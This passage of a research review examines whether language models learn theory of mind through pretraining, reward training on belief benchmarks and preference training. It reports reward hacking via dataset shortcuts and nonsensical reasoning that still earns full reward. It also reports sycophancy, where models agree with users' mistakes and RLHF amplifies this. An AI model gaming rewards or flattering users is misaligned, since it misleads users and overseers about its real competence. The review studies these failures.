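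Even with these doubts, the forecast looks too pessimistic about SocialIQA. But SocialIQA may largely measure general competence rather than social understanding. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on SocialIQA, three other common-sense tests, and eight tasks that call for related abilities. The common-sense scores helped to predict how well a model would do on false-belief passages, but were little help in predicting whether it would recognise sarcasm. SocialIQA scores did not predict performance on social tasks noticeably better than scores on tests about physical objects did.

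### Later scores on beliefs

The forecast was more accurate about beliefs, at least at first. When Sap and colleagues updated their paper in March 2023, GPT-4 got 59 percent on ToMi's questions about beliefs, no better than GPT-3 at its best. Two years later, *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Sap co-wrote, reported 95 percent for both o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 81 for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 4.

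All of these newer models had post-training, and Zhou and colleagues let them reason in writing before they answered. Developers had specifically trained the two best models to reason at length. So a good deal of the rise in ToMi scores probably came from something other than predicting more text, which is compatible with the forecast.

An experiment from the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) shows a similar jump. A character had last seen an object in a blue container, and the models had to estimate how likely she was to look for it in each of several containers. In one condition, GPT-4o assigned only 43 percent to the blue container, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, was nearly perfect.

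Conversations remain harder. In FANToM, another test that Zhou and colleagues used, people join and leave a discussion, so each of them misses part of it. The best model tested answered every question correctly for only 49 percent of the conversations, and o1 did so for 42 percent. This scoring is strict, because each conversation has about 17 questions. A model that got each question right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 17 right for only 42 percent of the conversations.

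The best evidence that text leaves something out comes from the passages about David and the wine. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* introduced them in 2022 and reported that GPT-3 got about 74.5 percent right, while people got 82.7 percent. The best model that Trott and colleagues tested in 2026 also got 74.5 percent.

They then compared the models with people in more detail. The word "thinks" affected people's answers by an amount within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could explain that effect. But whether the character saw the move affected people's answers much more than any model's. People seem to have learned to take this into account from something the models' training did not supply. However, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, so larger models might close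 the gap.

### Which gaps remain

Models can overcome some reporting bias. Liu and colleagues asked language models for the colours of 198 objects that each have one typical colour, such as carrots. Counting word pairs in Google Books gives the right colour for 44 percent of them. The largest GPT-3 got 82 percent right after five examples, and the smallest got 20 percent. A large model can apparently learn that a mention of a green banana is poor evidence about the colour of most bananas.

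It may be harder to learn from text what a person can see. GPT-4 failed tests by Shapira and colleagues that involved transparent containers, and they attributed the failure to writers' same habit of leaving out the obvious. Zhou and colleagues add that narrators often know everything, while people in a real situation know only part of what is happening.

The claim that text leaves out the words its writer rejected is true of any single text. But a model is trained on text from millions of writers, and some of them name the city when someone asks where a friend lives. The model also assigns a probability to every possible next word, which gives it some measure of how unusual a vague answer is.

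*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can explain a speaker's choice of words. In one example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" The two possible replies are a frank yes from someone who has been slacking off and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The task is to explain what each reply conveys and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10, and models also trained with SFT and DPO generally scored 8 or more.

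So pretraining does teach something about why people choose their words. But the test is easier than real conversation, because it supplies the alternative that a listener would have to think of. The gains from post-training may also partly reflect style, since GPT-4.1 scored the answers by comparing them with explanations that GPT-4o drafted.

The claim that readers never see the effect of words is much less true of forums and fiction than of encyclopaedias. On ChangeMyView, the poster's reply shows whether a comment persuaded them. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine thinks Mr Elton is courting her friend until he proposes to Emma herself, and the reader sees both the misunderstanding and its correction. Sap and colleagues suggest dialogues as better training material, so they object more to the usual mix of text than to writing itself. Still, a model in pretraining only reads about the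 effects of other people's words and gets no reactions to its own.

The evidence that models neglect secondary characters is weak. GPT-4 scored 7 points lower on questions about them, but these make up only a little over a quarter of the 400 questions sampled, so the gap amounts to roughly eight answers. Faulty questions that mix up the participants could account for some of those. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 made a mistake about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. This also suggests that models neglect secondary characters, but it comes from a single type of question.

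### What Sap and colleagues proposed instead

The first of their three remedies is socially richer data, such as dialogues and stories annotated with the characters' motives and feelings. The second is to design models around people, with structures or training objectives that help a model keep track of each person in a text. The third is learning by interaction, in which a model predicts what will happen next and, when it is wrong, learns why.

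They expected the third to work best when combined with pretraining, and the forms of supervision they listed for it include the human feedback that Ouyang and colleagues used. Post-training already goes some way beyond static text, so the later success of post-trained models is weak evidence against their view.

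## The view that it can be trained with questions that have right answers

If ordinary text teaches a model too little about belief, developers can train it on questions about belief that have right answers. The idea comes from mathematics and programming, where it has worked well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers, the model gradually wrote longer chains of reasoning and solved more problems. The Logic-RL project trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial logic puzzles, and the model also improved at competition mathematics. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the same approach works for theory of mind.

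A false-belief story, like a logic puzzle, has one right answer that a program can check. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that pretraining has already given models much of the knowledge they need, and that rewards can teach them to use it by reasoning before they answer. Lu and colleagues also saw reason for doubt, because social situations depend on context and common sense and fit rigid rules less well than mathematics does.

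### How a story becomes a reward

In the simplest SFT on belief questions, each example has a story, a question such as "Where will Sally look for the marble?" and the answer, "basket". The model isn't trained to explain why that answer is right.

RLVR can use the same stories and answer key, but the model has to write its own reasoning. It is prompted to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. A program then gives two rewards. In Lu and colleagues' version, the format reward is 1 if the markers are in place and −1 if they are not. The accuracy reward is 2 if the format and the answer are both right, and −2 otherwise. In the right format, a correct answer earns a total of 3 points and a wrong one earns −1.

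The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. PPO, the older algorithm, relies on a second model that estimates how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO does without it. The language model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the group's average. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the score of answer i, called its advantage, as

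Aᵢ = [ rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ] / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose a model answers the question about Sally eight times, always in the right format. It answers "basket" twice, earning 3 points each time, and "box" six times, earning −1 each time. The mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. Each right answer gets an advantage of 3 / 1.73 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −1 / 1.73 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, and it caps how far a single update can go.

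Later in training, the model might get seven of the eight right. Each right answer then has an advantage of only 0.38, and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per question than other methods do, because it calculates an answer's advantage entirely by comparing it with the others in its group.

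Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the two right answers works out what Sally saw and the other just says that the first place is usually correct, both get 1.73. If a third answer reasons well but wrongly names the box at the end, training makes all of its reasoning less likely.

### High scores and shrinking reasoning

Lu and colleagues needed a large supply of difficult questions. *Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had described a program that generates stories in which five characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one at a time. The stories have up to three such rounds, and in half of them characters also make false claims about where the object is. The questions range from where the object really is to fourth-order ones, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. In 2023 GPT-4 got no more than 60 percent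 of the questions right.

Lu and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 such questions. They added 1,200 from ExploreToM, a dataset whose designers used a search program to find stories that language models get wrong. The Hi-ToM training questions went no higher than third order because the researchers kept the fourth-order ones for testing. The table shows accuracy on 600 of these.

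| Qwen2.5 version | Untrained | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, for long texts | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

All these models had already been trained to follow instructions, so "untrained" here means not trained on belief questions. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 46 percent.

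These scores look too good. After RL, a model with half a billion parameters got 86 percent of the fourth-order questions right but only 54 percent of those in ToMi, the older collection of Sally-Anne stories, whose questions go no higher than second order.

Another reason for suspicion is that the written reasoning of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer got shorter as their scores rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88 percent shorter, while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41 to 79 percent. The two smallest models often just repeated the final answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". GRPO does not prevent it, because a correct answer gets the same reward with or without reasoning.

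The 7-billion models kept writing at length. GPT-4.1 rated the long-text version's reasoning for logic and for accuracy about the story, and the average rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72 out of 1. The 3-billion model's rating also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60, so its shorter reasoning was not necessarily worse. The researchers also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which had answered only 31 percent of the fourth-order questions correctly without it. With the long-text 7-billion model's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini got 92 percent right, and 77 percent when the researchers removed the concluding sentence. With the 3-billion model's reasoning, it got 76 and 56 percent. The larger model's reasoning was therefore more useful to GPT-4o-mini, although that reasoning may sometimes have mentioned the right container before the last sentence.

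The models trained by SFT had not practised any reasoning, but they did about as well as those trained by RL. A quarter of the training data gave similar results. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these tests without simulating anyone's mind step by step. A high score is therefore poor evidence of reasoning about beliefs. The SFT models may still have reasoned about beliefs, since a model can work something out internally without writing it down.

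SFT also reduced the models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to close to zero, whereas RL left them about the same. Perhaps SFT had taught the models to reply at once with a word or two, which doesn't work for problems that take several steps.

### Little improvement on unfamiliar tests

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether the skill transfers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, the test based on conversations that people join and leave. Training on each dataset alone and in every combination gave seven models. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the average of the whole training batch.

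They chose OpenToM as the held-out test, meaning one whose tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. Its stories were written by a language model and follow the pattern of the Sally-Anne test, but the characters also have likes and dislikes. In one story, Gael hates grapes and Ruben loves them. Both see some grapes in an envelope in the attic, and after Ruben leaves, Gael moves the grapes to a new hiding place.

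The models improved greatly on the kind of question they were trained on. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on its false-belief questions from 27 to 91.5 percent. But these questions have only two possible answers, so the model did much worse than guessing before this training. If it was choosing between the two answers, reversing every choice would have raised its score to 73 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting a bias.

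On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 57 and 62 percent, and the untrained model scored 59 percent when it reasoned before answering. The skill didn't even transfer to another kind of question about the same conversations. On questions that required listing everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, the model trained on FANToM alone got 41 percent right, compared with 43 percent for the untrained model. Training on ExploreToM lowered FANToM scores from 27 to 14.5 percent.

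The results on Hi-ToM were stranger. The table shows how training on questions of different orders affected accuracy.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

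The untrained model was generally less accurate on more deeply nested questions, as people are. The model trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Training on fourth-order questions alone almost halved accuracy on first-order ones. Anyone who can work out what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks should be able to work out what D thinks. Sarangi and Salam infer that the models had exploited some pattern in the dataset.

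The published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), adds that the models sometimes improved on unfamiliar tests, but unpredictably during training, and that improvement on one such test did not extend to others.

### The pattern in Hi-ToM

Zhong and colleagues found the same odd pattern. Their model, trained on Hi-ToM, got over 95 percent of third- and fourth-order questions right but 89.5 percent of the easier ones. Its reasoning made little sense. When asked what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, it worked out what Jack had seen and then attributed the same belief to everybody. The researchers looked through the data by hand and found that the right answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room.

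An invented story shows how this works:

Ben, Clara and Dev are in the kitchen, and the lemon is in the drawer. Ben leaves. Clara moves the lemon to the jar and leaves. Dev moves the lemon to the bowl and leaves.

Where does Ben think Clara thinks Dev thinks the lemon is? To work this out properly, we start with Ben, who last saw the lemon in the drawer and doesn't know about the later moves. He will assume that Clara thinks it is still there and that she thinks Dev does too, so the answer is the drawer. The rule gives the same answer in one step, because the lemon was in the drawer when Ben left. With the rule, Clara and Dev make no difference, so adding two more names would not make the question any harder.

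The reversed question is where Dev thinks Clara thinks Ben thinks the lemon is. The answer is again the drawer, because Dev and Clara both watched Ben leave while the lemon was in it. But the rule gives the bowl, where the lemon was when Dev left.

Zhong and colleagues report that their rule answers 95 percent of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99 percent of the third- and fourth-order ones. This is surprising because He and colleagues say they chose the people in each question at random, which should make questions like the reversed one common. The question about Oliver, Chloe, Lily, Avery and a tangerine, which Lu and colleagues print as an example, seems to be one of them. The tangerine was in a red drawer when Oliver last left the room, but the right answer is a blue pantry, where it was when Chloe last left. She had missed the last two rounds.

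A slightly different rule gives the right answer to the tangerine question and both lemon questions: find which of the people named left first, and say where the object was when they left. This rule is always right in a story where everyone starts together, leaves for good and hears nothing afterwards. A reader who understood the story could use the rule to save time, but someone who had only memorised it would fail if a character came back or looked through a window.

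Random choice of names would also help explain Sarangi and Salam's results. When five people leave one by one and a question names four of them, the first to leave is among the four 80 percent of the time. A model could therefore get at least 80 percent of fourth-order questions right by ignoring the names and always saying where the object was when the first person left. A first-order question names only one person, so this method is guaranteed to work only 20 percent of the time, though it also works whenever nobody moved the object between the first person's departure and the named person's. The estimate is rough because it leaves out conversations and later rounds. Still, the model trained only on fourth-order questions got 86 percent of those and 35 percent of first-order questions right, which is about what this method would produce.

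### An audit of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They showed a language model some questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might predict the answers without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a small program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as an option's length, predicted whether the option was correct.

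Four of the eight benchmarks had shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Lu and colleagues had trained on two of these and tested on three, and Sarangi and Salam had trained on three.

In ExploreToM, many questions ask which room something is in, and the answer is almost always the only room mentioned or the one mentioned most prominently. For questions about containers, the last container mentioned is right 72 percent of the time. Following these two rules gives the right answer for 87 percent of the dataset. In FANToM, some questions about facts include an option saying that the text "does not provide" the information, and that option is always wrong.

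The case against ToMi is weaker. The most successful rule there is to answer with the last container whenever the question is where an object "really" is. Neither the rule nor the question requires reasoning about belief, so the rule inflates a model's overall score without helping it answer questions about false beliefs.

The designers of these datasets had tried to prevent shortcuts. He et al. checked that the right answers in Hi-ToM were spread fairly evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the stories. This removed one kind of bias, as they believed, but a rule about who left when can still find the answer wherever it is in the story. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) compared datasets and concluded that those on which models score highest are probably easier because of such patterns. They advise test-builders not to rely on human checks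 alone.

Zhong and colleagues also measured the effect of training on such data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM in three ways: SFT, RL with written reasoning, and RL with the answer alone. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62 percent to between 94 and 96 with all three methods, but accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44 percent to 34 or 35. The 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the larger one, presumably because a small model can learn a simple rule. Other language models rated the reasoning for logical consistency, and the average rating fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 afterwards.

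If a simple rule answers most of the questions, SFT and RL can both teach it, and the reasoning that RL is supposed to encourage is unnecessary. This would explain why Lu and colleagues found little difference between the two methods.

### Training on cleaner questions

The four datasets that passed the audit were OpenToM, ToMATO (conversations between language models playing characters) and two sets that combine text with video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 2,800 OpenToM questions and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows these results and several tests of how far the training carried over.

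| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, all questions | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM, first-order | 50.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| OpenToM, second-order | 45.7% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| OpenToM, second-order, after training on first-order only | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| OpenToM stories edited to reverse the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
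| ToMATO, after training on OpenToM | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ToMATO, after training on ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |

RL did better than SFT here. On the main test, the difference came largely from second-order questions, and the two methods did equally well on first-order ones. We would expect this if written reasoning helps most when there are several steps to keep in order. RL with reasoning also scored higher than SFT, 76 percent to 65, on questions about how a character feels towards what someone else has done. SimToM and AutoToM, two methods that guide a model without this training through the steps, scored 50 and 57 percent on OpenToM as a whole.

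The edited stories are a good test for undiscovered shortcuts. GPT-5 changed a detail that determined the answer, such as "like" to "dislike", and left the rest of the story alone. A model that relied on the general look of the story would keep its old answer. The SFT model lost 17 points on the edited stories, and the RL model lost 8. From the two accuracy figures we can calculate the smallest possible share of stories that a model got right in both versions, out of those it got right originally:

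(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

This is (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891, or 79 percent, for the RL model and 59 percent for the SFT model. So the RL model must usually have responded to the detail that mattered. Some of its errors may not have been errors, because the researchers found that certain edits had left the right answer unclear.

The advantage seems to come from reasoning rather than from RL itself. When Zhong and colleagues used RL but had the model give only its answer, it scored 79 percent on OpenToM, less than with SFT. They also gave the RL model's reasoning, without the final answer, to the untrained model, and its score rose from 46 to 75 percent. That suggests the reasoning was relevant to the question. However, they did not try SFT on written explanations, which would have shown whether a model can learn to reason as well by imitation. They considered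 that comparison unfair because someone has to write the explanations or pay for a stronger model to do it.

### How much of the conflict this explains

Zhong and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Lu and colleagues over SFT and RL to shortcuts in the data, and their experiments support this. It's less clear that shortcuts explain the failures of transfer that Sarangi and Salam found. The model that scored 89 percent on OpenToM had trained on it, whereas Sarangi and Salam's models, which scored 57 to 62 percent, had not. The ToMATO result in the table is a fairer comparison. Training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5 to 70.4 percent, about an eighth of the improvement from training on ToMATO itself, which raised it to 90 percent, even though both datasets are clean.

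Accuracy on ExploreToM rose more, from 62 to 71 percent, after RL on OpenToM. But ExploreToM is one of the datasets that failed the audit, and a model might improve on it just by getting better at identifying the last container. The tests within OpenToM are more encouraging because the RL model handled unfamiliar places and deeper nesting, though these stories follow the same plan as the training stories.

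Part of the gain on OpenToM itself may also have come from learning to interpret the questions and answer in the expected form, which has little to do with belief. On yes-or-no questions about whether a character thinks an object is still where it started, the untrained model got about 50 percent, the same as guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several well-known gains from RLVR in other fields shrank substantially or disappeared once researchers tested the trained and untrained models under the same conditions, including the same prompts.

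The newer *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) complicates the comparison between SFT and RL. The study trained eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models on several datasets, including one type of OpenToM question, about whether an object is in its original place. On these questions, RL with free written reasoning beat SFT by 3 and 5 points for the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. SFT was better for the five smaller models, and the two were about equal for the largest, with 14 billion. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that small models gain less from written reasoning, but Zhong and colleagues found an advantage for RL even at 3 billion parameters.

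Oh and colleagues proposed having the model write a single if-then rule before answering, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher contains the oat milk ...". Across four datasets, the Qwen models averaged 74 percent with such rules and 67 percent with either free reasoning or SFT. Most of this advantage came from a short round of SFT that first taught the models the rule format. Without it, rules beat free reasoning by less than one point.

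Their examples also show that a response can earn the full reward even when its reasoning makes no sense. In one story, Noah sees a sweater in a bucket and leaves before Hannah moves the sweater. The smallest model wrote the rule "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket," then correctly answered that he would look in the bucket. The program checked that the response contained an "if" and that the answer was right, so this response would have earned the full reward.

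### Small models and questions without a key

These experiments show that training small models on a few thousand questions with right answers can produce high scores on more questions of the same kind. On clean data, a 7-billion-parameter model can also learn something about second-order beliefs that still applies after a change of setting and a reversed detail. No one has yet shown that this training gives a small model a general ability to reason about minds, and the weak transfer between datasets is evidence that it doesn't.

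Much larger models may behave differently. None of these studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and developers of frontier models use far more reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks. A model that has learned to reason well about mathematics and code may need less practice with belief questions, or may benefit more from it.

Zhong and colleagues stopped at second-order beliefs because every dataset they knew of with deeper questions had serious shortcuts. We therefore don't know whether reinforcement learning can teach third- or fourth-order reasoning, despite scores of over 90 percent on questions that appear to require it.

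The method also depends on having the right answers. A program that generates a story about a lemon can calculate what each character believes, but it can't calculate what the rejected job applicant feels. On ToMATO, RL with reasoning beat SFT on questions about beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge, but did slightly worse on questions about emotions, scoring 88.8 percent to SFT's 90.0. Questions about emotions are also the ones for which a single right answer is hardest to defend.

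All of these models answered questions about characters who could not reply. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether a model would use what it had learned when it had to act. A model could correctly say that Ruben believes the grapes are still in the envelope but fail to tell him that Gael has moved them.

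## The view that training on human approval teaches models to please, not to understand

The rejected job applicant can say whether she liked a reply, even though nobody can write an answer key for it. The best argument for preference training is that people tend to like answers that fit what they meant. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email to her boss without mentioning that the email is really an apology. She will prefer a version that keeps the apology over one that cuts it. Over thousands of such choices, a model that infers what people want will earn more reward than one that takes their words literally. Preference training may also help with questions about belief, since OLMo 2's answers about David and the wine improved after SFT and DPO.

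The case against RLHF teaching social understanding is that a rater can like a reply for reasons other than being understood. The reply may rest on a lucky guess about what she wanted, or it may agree with her when she is wrong.

### How a guess beats a question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters find it hard to judge a clarifying question by itself, because its value depends on what the model does with the answer. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered a question about football as though the word had only one meaning. They suspect that raters would rather see a complete answer that assumes too much than a clarifying question.

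Suppose a user writes "Tell Priya I can't come on Saturday." One possible reply is a finished message that apologises and suggests another day. The other is a question: "Do you want to suggest another day, or just let her know?" Let's say that 60 percent of the people who write this do want to suggest another day, and that 90 percent of them prefer the finished message to the question. Of the other 40 percent, only a quarter prefer it. The share of all raters who choose the guess is

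0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to these choices puts the guess ahead by

r(guess) − r(question) = log(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58

Reinforcement learning then enlarges this lead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about the model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting. In the notation used so far, it is

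π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp[ r(x, y) / β ]

So training multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.58 / β). If the starting model guesses half the time and β is 1, the trained model guesses 64 percent of the time, as often as the raters would choose the guess. If β is 0.05, the odds of guessing become about 100,000 to one. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction, and it can turn a modest majority among raters into a fixed habit in the model.

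Guessing may still be the right policy. Asking a question delays every user, while guessing inconveniences only the 40 percent who get the wrong message. Asking is therefore better only if correcting a wrong message is more than two and a half times as much trouble as answering a question. That is doubtful for a short draft, but likely if the model has already sent the message. The ratings don't measure how much trouble either one causes.

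### Grounding Gaps

The best-known evidence that preference training discourages questions is *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 emotional support conversations, 100 English lessons and 100 appeals for charity. Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the model's message and the one the human had originally written.

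It looked for follow-up questions, which ask for more information; clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; and messages that only acknowledge, such as "I see". In one lesson, a student says she leads her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks whether she means a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility.

| Emotional support conversations | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 |
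|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% |

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, first with SFT and then with DPO, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. They measured how often the model did the same thing as the human supporter at the same point, correcting for chance. More SFT made no difference, but agreement fell as DPO training continued, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

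These correlations concern when the model did these things, not how often. The DPO model asked fewer follow-up questions than the SFT model (16 percent of messages against 20), but it acknowledged more (19 percent against 12) and asked slightly more clarifying questions (0.9 percent against 0.5). The evidence is more uniform for a set of Llama models that another group had trained on human ratings, where both agreement and frequency fell on average after DPO and after PPO.

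The training data offer a likely reason. Only 12 percent of the SFT examples contained a question from the assistant. In the preference data, questions appeared in 14 percent of the preferred answers and 18 percent of the rejected ones, so a model could learn that asking a question makes a reply less likely to be preferred. But these preferences were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about what human raters dislike.

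### Whether current models ask

Models from 2026 still tend to answer before asking for clarification. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests for facts, database searches and charts. A simulated user answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. Without instructions to ask questions, both models asked very few and made about one wrong assumption per conversation.

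This could mean that the models don't notice the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this on ten older models, up to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the same questions to respond to, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers more than admissions of uncertainty. However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may have seemed to recognise ambiguity partly because they tend to say yes when asked about it.

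Telling a model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem, because it then asks too many. On the factual questions, the instruction cut GPT-5.4's wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But it also raised the number of repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and accuracy fell from 63 to 60 percent. Shaikh and colleagues had seen much the same in GPT-3.5, which went from asking too few follow-up questions to asking about one and a half times as many as the human supporters, while the timing of its questions barely improved. Dutta and colleagues did better with a prompt based on the model's actual mistakes, which raised the share of factual conversations with neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question from 32 to 39 percent.

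Models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), models did office tasks with some information missing and could ask a simulated user for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Both models that asked did so late, on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the work. In a separate test, the researchers supplied a missing goal at set points. Models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78 percent of tasks when they received the goal 10 percent of the way through, on 50 percent when they received it 30 percent of the way through, and on 40 percent when they never received it.

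How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. On tasks with unclear or missing information, the models asked for clarification in about a tenth of runs with three of the harnesses and in 27 percent with the fourth. So developers can change the rate of asking without retraining the model, which means a low rate isn't a fixed result of preference training.

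### Agreement and the user who is wrong

The other charge is that training on approval teaches sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering the user when another response would be better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia studied prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

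They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy rarer on most prompts, but more common on the substantial minority where agreement scored higher.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The case for learning social understanding from approval is strongest when users rate replies to their own prompts, because they know what they meant. But they are also the raters most likely to hold any mistaken beliefs the prompts express. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than ratings from others.

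Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three collections of human choices between replies. They took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest when the user was right. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. That fits the conjecture, though the collections differ in many other ways.

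If human choices favour agreement only slightly, sycophancy may have another source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families after each stage of training. The table shows their results, averaged across the families.

| What the test counts as sycophancy | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
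|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating, hedging or accepting the user's premise in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, while SFT had a far larger effect on the replies about personal matters. The OLMo 3 family sided with users' opinions 82 percent of the time after preference training and 93.5 percent after the RLVR stage that followed. This is strong evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy. Human approval may still contribute through SFT, because developers often take SFT answers from other chatbots, which may have learned from approval themselves.

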